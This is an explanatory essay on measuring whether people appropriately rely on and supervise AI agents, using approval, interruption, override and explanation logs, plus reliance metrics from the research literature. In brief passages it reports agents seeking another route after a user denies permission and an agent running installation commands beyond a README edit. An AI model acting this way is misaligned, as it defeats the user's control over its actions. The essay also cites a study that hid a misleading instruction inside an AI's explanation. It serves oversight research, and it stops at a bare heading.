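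Experienced users auto-approve more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often, so scoring auto-approval as trust and interruption as distrust gives contradictory results. Anthropic suggests that the two groups supervise the agent differently. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, and it means the two rates are not independent. A user who turns off approval prompts can no longer object by refusing one, so more of their objections will show up as interruptions even if their opinion of the agent hasn't changed.

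It is debatable how much supervision the higher rate represents. Anthropic takes it as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says of the same data that experienced users do not intervene much more often. A rise from 5% to 9% of turns fits both descriptions. At least nine in ten turns ran without an interruption, and the log can't show whether anyone was watching them.

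The experienced users may also have preferred more autonomy from the start, since they used Claude Code heavily. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Anthropic also points out that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may just reflect people taking time to change their settings. It adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

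The reasons for interruption are more informative than the rate. Anthropic had its model Claude read a sample of 500,000 interruptions, along with the surrounding sessions, and group them by cause.

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to go on alone | 7% |
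| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To change the requirements partway through | 5% |

The last three groups, 19% of the total, may involve no doubt about the agent. The largest group includes both users who had left something out of their instructions and users who had spotted a mistake, and these two reasons for interrupting have nearly opposite implications for trust. The list omits about a third of the interruptions, and Claude inferred the reasons from the transcripts alone. Still, scoring every interruption as distrust would clearly misclassify many of them.

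Developers' accounts also suggest that they interrupt agents mostly to steer them. In the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, mainly when it strayed from the intent, scope or direction of the task. In an example from *SWE-chat*, a user asked for a change to a project's README file, but the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

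The agent's own behaviour affects the interruption rate too. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. When an agent asks at the right moment, the user doesn't need to interrupt, so a new version that asked fewer questions could be interrupted more often even if users trusted it just as much. The log should therefore include the agent's questions as well as the user's actions.

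Within Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This does not contradict the rise among outside users, because it compares one company's staff over time and counts interventions per session instead of per turn. But either result alone could mislead readers about how people respond to a better agent.

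### Who is left in an approval rate

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), real users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, close to the shop's 96%, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company published these figures in August 2026 to support changing the default from asking the user to having an automated check review each action, so it had a reason to present manual approval as a formality.

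Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but that such a high approval rate suggests many users are clicking reflexively. That inference is weaker if most commands are safe, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The rejected plans show that Claude Code users are willing to say no. They don't show that people read plans and ignore prompts, because a plan usually contains more to disagree with, and a developer may reject a good plan just to add a missing detail.

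Interviews give some support to the explanation that users approve reflexively. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than an increase in trust. It also notes that agents look for another route after a user denies permission. One objection could therefore produce several rejected prompts, which an analyst should not count as separate opinions.

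The 97% also leaves out everyone who has stopped seeing prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. As of June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. About 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. These percentages have different denominators (prompts, plans, sessions and users), so they cannot be combined into one measure of trust.

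The approval rate can fall when trusting users turn off approval prompts, even if nobody's trust has changed. Suppose the shop has ten clerks, who each see 100 proposals a month. Five trust the agent completely and accept everything, and five are warier and accept 90 proposals each. The approval rate is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The shop then lets clerks turn off the prompts, and the five trusting ones do. The other five still accept 450 of their 500 proposals, so the approval rate falls to 90%, and half of the agent's work now goes through unseen.

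The approval rate among users who still see prompts can also rise, if those who turn prompts off are mostly people who were fed up with them and kept rejecting them. People don't turn off prompts only out of trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically. Some of these users had accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. An evaluator should therefore report the approval rate next to the share of work that reached a person for approval, and find out why people changed the setting.

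Public log collections also leave people out. *AgentLogs* (2026) points out that *SWE-chat* depends on developers who install a logging tool and choose to save its records, which biases it towards sessions that went well. *AgentLogs* avoids this by collecting 635,886 sessions, including failures, that were already public on the code-hosting site GitHub. However, nearly all of these sessions come from a single agent.

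### What checking looks like in a log

A log may not contain any single action that separates careful reviewers from careless ones. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without evaluating it. They mentioned writing short prompts, skimming summaries, approving commands unread and watching YouTube while the agent worked, but no single behaviour consistently marked good or bad oversight. A short prompt could mean that someone wasn't thinking or that they had specified the task efficiently, and a long exchange could consist of little more than "this did not work, fix this".

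Dissanayake and colleagues then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two of each person's tasks, the code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of the 71 usable cases (39%), although in 65 cases (92%) they had done something beyond the compulsory check, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own code. A log that counted such actions as careful review would therefore have included many cases in which the fault was not fixed.

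Finding the fault depended on whether participants tested the right thing. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total but ignored them. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would reveal this, but running the supplied example might not. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, and in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

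Participants' confidence did not help identify failures either. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 failures with a valid rating. Time spent was more useful, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes where they did not, though some of the extra time probably went on the repair. They also went without typing for 62% of the time in successful cases and 43% in the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and cursor movement did not differ between the two. A measure of engagement based on clicks and keystrokes could therefore miss time people spend checking.

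The order of events may matter too. Participants fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task the agent did correctly came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it is a good reason to log the sequence of events rather than only daily totals.

### When people override nearly everything

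Hospitals have logged overrides for much longer than software companies have. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the hospital's software often shows an alert, which the doctor can override. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (Felisberto and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 studies and found that doctors overrode 90% of these alerts. The studies varied too much for the average to be a reliable guide to any particular hospital. A later review, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), put the average at 79.8%, with a range from 55.4% to 95.7%.

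A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that users distrust the software, because many of the alerts may not have been worth acting on. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at one large hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 drug-interaction alerts in the most severe category. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and made a recommendation in only 3.2% of them. A single combination of blood-thinning drugs produced about half of the alerts.

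Some overrides follow the software's advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did what they said, about 60% of the "overrides" were closer to acceptance, but the doctors could not record that with the override button.

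An alert warns a doctor about the doctor's own decision, whereas a refund proposal is work that the shop has delegated, so nobody should expect the shop's clerks to override 90% of proposals. The hospital data are still useful because researchers have judged whether the overrides were right. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 such studies, covering many kinds of alert, in which reviewers considered between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. A 90% override rate might therefore mean that doctors are right to ignore a bad system or that they routinely dismiss good warnings, and a very low rate is no easier to interpret.

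## How do approvals and overrides become a measure of appropriate reliance?

An override rate is much easier to interpret once the evaluator knows which of the agent's actions were sound, though finding that out can be the hardest part of an evaluation. Suppose the shop has determined that, of 200 refund proposals, 180 were sound and 20 were faulty. Two clerks, A and B, each reviewed all 200.

| | A accepted | A overrode | B accepted | B overrode |
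|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 sound proposals | 176 | 4 | 179 | 1 |
| 20 faulty proposals | 18 | 2 | 15 | 5 |

Both clerks overrode six proposals, or 3%, so counting approvals and overrides would show no difference between them. The evaluator can use the table to calculate two figures that are more useful. The catch rate is the share of faulty proposals the reviewer overrides, which is 10% for A (2 of 20) and 25% for B (5 of 20). The false override rate is the share of sound proposals the reviewer overrides, which is 2.2% for A (4 of 180) and 0.6% for B (1 of 180). Neither clerk caught many faults, but B did better on both measures.

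A made the right decision on 178 of the 200 proposals (89%) and B on 184 (92%). A clerk who accepted everything unread would have been right 180 times (90%), so the shop would have made two fewer mistakes without A's reviews. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, which is about tests that let job candidates use AI. A candidate who can't do the human part of a task can still submit the AI's own answer, and Peh and colleagues call the success rate of the best such low-effort strategy the "AI floor". The floor for the shop's clerks is 90%, and a reviewer's accuracy is hard to judge without knowing it.

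Twenty faulty proposals are also too few to rank the clerks with confidence. A's long-run catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, and B's from about 11% to 47%.

### Separating skill from caution

A clerk can raise their catch rate just by rejecting more of everything. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out signals from noise. It measures the clerk's ability to tell faulty work from sound work separately from their general willingness to override. Peh and colleagues use it to model tasks in which people check an AI's work.

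The theory assumes that each proposal gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. The impressions from sound proposals form a bell curve, and those from faulty proposals form another of the same width, further along the scale. The reviewer overrides any proposal that looks worse than a threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, and a d′ of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell sound proposals from faulty ones. The criterion (c) is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between the peaks, so a reviewer with a high criterion rarely overrides anything.

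Both formulas use the function z, which converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

For A, z(0.10) is −1.28. Only 10% of faulty proposals look bad enough for A to override them, so A's bar is 1.28 standard deviations above the peak for faulty proposals. z(0.022) is −2.01, so the bar is 2.01 standard deviations above the peak for sound proposals. The two peaks are therefore 2.01 − 1.28 = 0.73 apart, which is A's d′. The bar's height above the midpoint between the peaks is the average of 1.28 and 2.01, or about 1.65.

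B's bar is 0.67 standard deviations above the peak for faulty proposals and 2.54 above the peak for sound ones. The unrounded distances give a d′ of about 1.86 and a criterion of about 1.61. The clerks' criteria are nearly the same, so B is better at choosing what to object to rather than simply quicker to object.

With so few overrides, a single decision can change d′ a lot. If B had overridden one more sound proposal, B's d′ would have fallen from 1.86 to 1.61. If B had overridden no sound proposals, B's d′ would have been infinite. Analysts often avoid infinite values by adding half an override to each count and one proposal to each total, which changes the clerks' scores to 0.78 and 1.76.

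An experiment with used cars shows why the two quantities are worth separating. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the cars' asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI model that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides went against correct advice. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations.

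Participants who saw only the overall verdict were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for those who had the fullest display. Mishra and colleagues count this as higher appropriate reliance, but they also show that people with more information overrode the AI less often both when it was right and when it was wrong. The false override rate fell from 32.2% to 22.6%, and the catch rate fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Calculated from these rates, d′ rose only slightly, from about 0.31 to 0.38, while the criterion rose from about 0.31 to 0.56. Participants with the fullest display did better mainly because they followed the AI more often, and following it every time would have made them right 75% of the time.

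### What the mistakes cost

Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed fault and a needless override, but the two are rarely equally bad. For example, a faulty refund might cost a shop $50 on average if it goes through, while a needless override might cost $10 in delay and apologies.

| Reviewer | Missed faults | Needless overrides | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 × $50 | 4 × $10 | $940 |
| B | 15 × $50 | 1 × $10 | $760 |
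| Someone who accepts everything | 20 × $50 | 0 | $1,000 |
| Someone who overrides everything | 0 | 180 × $10 | $1,800 |

A now saves the shop $60 compared with accepting everything, though paying a clerk to read 200 proposals might well cost more. A made four needless overrides to catch two faults, so A's reviews are worth having only if a missed fault costs more than twice as much as a needless override.

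The costs also determine how readily a clerk should override. Overriding is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above one in six (about 17%), the point at which the expected cost of accepting (1/6 × $50) equals that of overriding (5/6 × $10). Under the bell-curve model, A overrides only when the chance of a fault reaches about 27%, and B only when it reaches about 69%.

Both clerks should therefore override more often, but B would gain far more. With the best possible bar, B would catch 14 or 15 of the faults and make about 19 needless overrides, cutting the cost from $760 to about $460. A's cost would fall only from $940 to about $890, because A is too poor at telling which proposals are faulty. Changing the instructions could improve B's results a lot, but A needs training or better evidence about each case. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curves, and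 six overrides per clerk are too few to confirm it.

An average cost per fault is also a rough guide when an agent's actions differ a lot in their consequences. If the same agent could delete a database column, failing to catch one bad deletion might cost more than all the bad refunds in a year, so an evaluator should estimate the cost of each kind of fault separately.

### Measures from research on AI advice

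Most research on appropriate reliance is about AI systems that advise people and leave the decision to them. Many of these studies use a procedure called the judge-advisor system, in which a person gives an answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Researchers can use the first answer to calculate several other measures.

Suppose each proposal is either to pay or to refuse a refund, and the shop asked both clerks for their own decision before showing them the proposal. In these first decisions, each clerk was right in 150 of the 180 cases where the agent's proposal was sound, and in 12 of the 20 where it was faulty. Each clerk therefore initially disagreed with the agent in 42 cases. The agent was right in 30 of these and the clerk in 12. In the other eight faulty cases, the clerk made the same mistake as the agent. Suppose also that the clerks only overrode proposals they had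 initially disagreed with.

| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the agent's ÷ all decisions | 194/200 = 97% | 194/200 = 97% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the agent's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 36/42 = 86% | 36/42 = 86% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to a correct proposal ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the agent was right | 26/30 = 87% | 29/30 = 97% |
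| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Correct first answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the agent was wrong | 2/12 = 17% | 5/12 = 42% |

The two clerks have the same agreement rate and switch fraction because neither formula accounts for who was right. The same problem affects real data. Across four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions, Campagner et al. (2026) found that clinicians agreed with the AI at rates of up to 81%, but appropriate reliance varied.

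For answers on a continuous scale, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a clerk first thinks a customer is owed $100, sees the agent propose $180 and then pays $120, the weight of advice is 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the clerk ignored the advice, and 1 means the clerk adopted it completely. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the switch fraction and the weight of advice describe how much people rely on an AI, and that measuring whether that reliance is appropriate is harder.

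Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed RAIR and RSR for this purpose in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They argue that counting how often people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice doesn't show what they would have done alone. B accepted 15 faulty proposals, giving up a right answer in seven cases and never having one in the other eight. The shop might prevent some of the seven by changing how the agent presents its proposals. B may need more knowledge or evidence to avoid the other eight.

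To try out the measures, Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was right half the time. RAIR was 29.6% with plain advice and 38.9% when the screen highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. RSR was 71.9% with plain advice and 69.5% with highlighting, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but this seems too generous. People switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time and to correct advice 29.6% of the time, so they seem to have mostly kept their first answers whatever the AI advised. With the highlighted words, the figures were 30.5% for wrong advice and 38.9% for correct advice, which is better evidence that people could tell the two apart. Evaluators should always report RSR and RAIR together, because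 a person who never changed an answer would have an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of 0%.

### When nobody recorded a first answer

People who approve an agent's actions seldom give an answer of their own first. The shop's clerks see the proposal as soon as they open the case, and working out every refund beforehand would use up the time the agent is supposed to save. An evaluator who knows which actions were faulty can calculate the catch rate and the false override rate from the log, but not RAIR or RSR. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice, so most of this research describes a situation that an agent's supervisor is rarely in.

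An evaluator has three ways to estimate what clerks would have decided without the agent. A study could ask clerks for their own decision on a random sample of cases, perhaps one in twenty, before revealing the agent's proposal. It could also give the same cases to comparable clerks who work without the agent. If 60% of these clerks get a case right but only 25% of reviewers do after seeing a faulty proposal, the proposal is probably misleading people, though the comparison can't show what any particular reviewer would have done alone. Finally, the same clerks could decide each case alone and then again with the agent, but they may remember their earlier answers.

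*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes deliberately making an AI system worse to see whether people follow its advice on problems they would solve better alone. To identify those problems, the tester again needs some idea of what people can do without the system.

Asking for an answer first may also change how people review. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that make people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved appropriate reliance. Requiring a first answer is one such design, so clerks might look more careful in the study than they are at work.

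### Relying too often or in the wrong cases

Counting mistakes case by case can also lead to contradictory advice. The results suggest that A should accept more of the agent's proposals, because they were more accurate than A's decisions, but also fewer, because 18 of A's 22 mistakes came from accepting faulty proposals. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out this contradiction in published studies and resolve it by separating how often people rely on an AI from how well they choose when to do so.

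Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. In the shop's pay-or-refuse decisions, this is the same as the switch fraction. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who can choose either the person's answer or the AI's and makes the best possible use of the available information. The comparison uses four scores, which can be in money or any other measure of success:

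- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- The constrained benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score when they have to follow the AI as often as the person did.
- The actual score is what the person achieved.

Two formulas then divide up the loss:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

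discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

If the score is the number of correct decisions, the shop's baseline is 180, because the agent alone gets 180 right and each clerk alone gets 162. An ideal decision-maker would follow the agent in 30 of the 42 disagreements, or 71%, and get 192 right, missing only the eight cases in which the clerk and the agent were both wrong. Both clerks followed the agent in 36 disagreements, or 86%, so both relied on it too much. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the agent 36 times would get six of the disagreements wrong and 186 decisions right overall.

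| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 178 | 184 |
| Reliance loss | (192 − 186) ÷ 12 = 0.50 | (192 − 186) ÷ 12 = 0.50 |
| Discrimination loss | (186 − 178) ÷ 12 = 0.67 | (186 − 184) ÷ 12 = 0.17 |

Both clerks lose half of the possible gain by following the agent too often. A loses another two thirds of it by following the agent in the wrong cases, which brings A's total loss to more than the possible gain and leaves A below the baseline. The example exaggerates how much the clerks could gain, because its ideal decision-maker knows who is right each time, while a real one would have only probabilities. Guo and colleagues used a similarly generous benchmark for their main results and confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious one.

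Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments and reached a different conclusion from the original study about one of them. In that study, Bansal and colleagues had given people multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it too much, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on, so just persuading people to trust it less would have barely improved their results.

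In another of the experiments, by Lai and Tan, the AI was much better than the participants at spotting fake hotel reviews. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own answers, and always following the AI would have beaten the participants in every condition. Before blaming the human reviewers, an evaluator should check how far the benchmark is above the baseline. If the gap is small, even very good human review can't improve the decisions much.

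The third experiment tested whether asking people for an answer before they see the AI's prediction affects their accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered first and those who saw the prediction straight away. In a reanalysis, Guo and colleagues found that the baselines and benchmarks differed between the two groups, which gives some reason to reconsider that conclusion.

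### Advice that is a set or a range

An agent may offer several options, or a range such as "refund $150 to $180", to show that it is uncertain. One method, conformal prediction, builds sets that are guaranteed to contain the right answer a specified share of the time on average. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the value of these sets for human decisions remains unclear, because it is uncertain how the guarantee relates to people's goals.

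The measures for single answers don't fit this kind of advice well. The weight of advice formula requires one number, and a clerk whose first estimate was $160 neither clearly agrees nor clearly disagrees with a range of $150 to $180. *A Framework for Measuring Appropriate Reliance on Set-Valued AI Advice* (Mishra and Schoeffer, 2026; a different Mishra from the car experiment) proposes separate measures for categories and for numbers. For categories, the measures are the rates of correct reliance on the AI and on oneself. For numbers, they are the quantity of reliance (whether the person used the advice) and its quality (whether using it made their final estimate more accurate than their first).

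Suppose a clerk first estimates a refund of $100, then sees the range of $150 to $180 and pays $150. The correct refund is $140. The advice was wrong in the sense that the range excluded the correct amount, but using it reduced the clerk's error from $40 to $10, so calling this over-reliance would be misleading. Like RAIR and RSR, these measures require an answer given before the advice.

### Disagreement over the definition

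Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for several of these quantities. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) calls the state of research "rather chaotic and unstructured". Some researchers count anyone who follows advice as relying on it. Others argue that reliance is visible only when the person's first answer differed from the advice, because otherwise the agreement may be a coincidence. B over-relied on the agent 15 times under the broader definition and seven times under the narrower one.

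Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the broader view and ten that used the narrower one. The remaining two studies used a third view, based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. Its terms can confuse readers who know the other two views. When a person starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's correct one, Schemmer and colleagues call it "correct AI reliance", but under the third view it is "beneficial over-reliance".

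Researchers have not agreed on an acceptance rate above which reliance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three tests that researchers use, and the shop's clerks would fail only one of them.

| Reliance is excessive if people accept ... | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| more proposals than the agent gets right | 97% against 90%: excessive | 97% against 90%: excessive |
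| faulty proposals more often than sound ones | 90% against 98%: not excessive | 75% against 99%: not excessive |
| faulty proposals they would have got right alone more often than sound ones they would have got wrong alone | 83% against 87%: not excessive | 58% against 97%: not excessive |

Both clerks get the same result on each of these tests, although B is clearly more discriminating. Anyone even slightly better than chance at choosing what to reject will probably pass the last two tests.

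Schemmer and colleagues set a much stricter standard, calling reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. B meets this standard, reaching 92% with the agent, compared with 90% for the agent alone and 81% for B alone. A doesn't meet it, and neither did the participants in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. Since the same clerk can pass or fail depending on the definition, the most useful thing a study can publish is the underlying counts, which readers can use to calculate whichever measure they prefer.

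### Tasks with many steps

All of these measures work best when each decision stands alone, and Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow how reliance develops over time. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* that AI agents increasingly act while people take on a supporting role. If the agent or a rule decides when to ask for approval, a catch rate covers only the actions that reached a person. Suppose that, besides the 20 faulty proposals B saw, the agent made ten faulty payments below the limit for automatic refunds. B caught 25% of the faulty proposals, but only 17% of all the agent's faults.

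Errors in a long task often depend on each other. An agent might open the wrong customer's order, calculate a refund from it, email the customer and update the stock record. If every step counts as a separate error, a clerk who notices the wrong order immediately has caught one out of one, a clerk who notices only at the email has caught one out of three, and a clerk who never notices has missed four, even though all four come from a single misread order. It would be better to count each mistake once, at its source, and to record how many steps passed before the reviewer stopped it and whether anything irreversible had happened by then.

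The evaluator must also decide whether to judge the steps after an error against the previous step or against the correct outcome. If the email accurately announces a refund that the agent miscalculated, it is sound given the previous step but faulty given what the customer is owed. Either rule is defensible, but catch rates calculated under different rules aren't comparable.

A single approval may also cover many actions. If each action has an independent 10% chance of being faulty, a plan of ten actions has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of containing no faults. If the shop's 200 actions arrived as 20 such plans, about 13 plans would contain a fault, and a clerk who approved 97% of plans would approve nearly all of those 13. But if the 20 faulty actions were concentrated in two plans, the other 18 would be sound. The share of faulty actions is the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to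 work out the share of faulty plans separately.

Scoring a decision about a plan action by action would also be unfair to the reviewer. A clerk who rightly rejects a ten-action plan because of one serious fault would be scored as making nine false overrides, one for each sound action. The evaluator should score the plan as a whole when the clerk can only accept or reject all of it, and can score each action when the clerk can edit them individually. The harm from clicking "don't ask again" is the total harm from the faulty actions it later allows.

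Long tasks also reduce the amount of evidence. If the 20 faulty actions all came from four tasks, the shop has seen each clerk respond to about four independent problems, so the ranges given earlier are too narrow. An analyst can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole tasks, instead of individual actions, at random from the data and recalculating the catch rate each time.

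## What does a request for an explanation reveal?

Monday's log contains one request for an explanation, when the clerk opened the agent's reasons for refund C and accepted the refund after 50 seconds. Shukla lists such requests alongside acceptances and overrides, but they are harder to interpret than either because opening the reasons doesn't commit the clerk to anything. The clerk may have thought $180 looked wrong, been confused by the proposal, or been curious about how the agent works. They may also routinely check every large refund, or may already have decided to pay and wanted something to write down in case the finance department asked.

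Of the reasons a user might ask for an explanation, only suspicion clearly implies low trust. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) treat follow-up questions partly as a sign of dissatisfaction, because psychologists have found that children are less likely to repeat a question after a satisfying answer. But they add that a satisfying answer can also make people more curious about related matters, so a satisfied user might ask more questions than a dissatisfied one.

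### Telling the reasons apart

An evaluator can narrow down the reasons by looking at which actions people ask about and what they do next.

| Reason for asking | Where requests would be most common | What would often follow |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Proposals that look wrong | An override or a correction |
| Diligence | Large or irreversible actions, whether sound or faulty | A check of the reasons against the order history |
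| Confusion | Unfamiliar kinds of case, and the first weeks of use | Another question, or a word with a colleague |
| Curiosity | New features, and the first weeks of use | Acceptance after a quick look |
| A need to justify the decision | Cases that someone may audit | A note for the file, perhaps copied from the agent's reasons |

These are guesses about typical behaviour, and one click can have several causes, but the timing of a request can rule some out. If a clerk opens the reasons only after accepting, the explanation can't have influenced that decision. A high request rate is not alarming in itself. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) describes a tutoring system that explained its hints on demand. People opened the explanations for three quarters of the hints they received, but they probably didn't distrust that many.

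Reading time is of limited use for telling whether someone who requests an explanation considers it carefully or merely opens it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Some of them saw an explanation containing a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of them missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. Yet final answers given in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for answers that took more than 20 seconds. People may have spent longer on the harder cases.

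Participants also took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. They took four times as long with a text explanation as with none, probably because text takes time to read. An evaluator should therefore compare reading times only between explanations of similar length and cases of similar difficulty.

People who request fewer explanations as they gain experience with an agent may have learned how it works, or they may have stopped checking it. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites research in which developers who saw more code changes from agents approved more of them and commented on them less. Evaluators can distinguish learning from reduced checking by measuring whether people still catch the same share of the agent's errors as their requests decline.

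People may also fail to ask for an explanation when they should. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, five of whom had accepted an agent's plan without fully understanding it, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result. One of them later lost half an hour to a problem they would have avoided by reading a section they had left unread. The shop therefore can't assume that a clerk who never opens the agent's reasons finds the agent easy to understand.

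### Three measures and a worked example

If the evaluator knows which actions were sound, three measures make requests more informative:

- The request rate is the share of actions that a person asked about, calculated separately for sound and faulty actions.
- The change rate is the number of decisions that changed after an explanation, divided by the number of explanations opened.
- The correct change rate is the number of changes from a wrong decision to a right one, divided by all changes.

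The last two measures require a provisional decision, which an ordinary log doesn't contain. The shop could ask clerks to mark "probably accept" or "probably reject" before they open the reasons. Like asking for a first answer, this might make them more careful than usual. Researchers already use similar measures. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists one study that counted decision changes and another that counted how often explanations led people to right or wrong decisions.

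Suppose a third clerk reviews the same 200 proposals as A and B, and opens the explanations for 36 of the 180 sound ones and 10 of the 20 faulty ones.

| Provisional decision → final decision | 36 sound proposals | 10 faulty proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Accept → accept | 23 | 3 |
| Accept → reject | 1 | 1 |
| Reject → accept | 9 | 4 |
| Reject → reject | 3 | 2 |

The request rate is 20% for sound proposals and 50% for faulty ones, so the clerk's questions do correlate with faults. After reading the reasons, the clerk changed 15 of 46 decisions, a change rate of 33%. Ten of those changes were correct (67%), and the number of right decisions rose from 30 to 35.

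The explanations made the clerk more accurate overall, but 13 of the 15 changes were towards accepting. The clerk was going to reject six of the ten faulty proposals before reading the reasons, and rejected only three afterwards. At the costs used earlier, $50 for a missed fault and $10 for a needless override, the final decisions cost the shop $390, whereas the provisional ones would have cost $320. An evaluator should therefore report the correct change rate separately for sound and faulty actions (here nine out of ten and one out of five), although five changes are far too few to support a firm conclusion.

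In a fair test of explanations, the clerk's requests are similar, and each is randomly answered with either an explanation or only the chance to look again. Comparing the proposals the clerk asked about with the rest would be a mistake, because people tend to ask about the cases they find difficult, and their results there may be worse even if the explanations help.

### Whether people ask more about wrong answers

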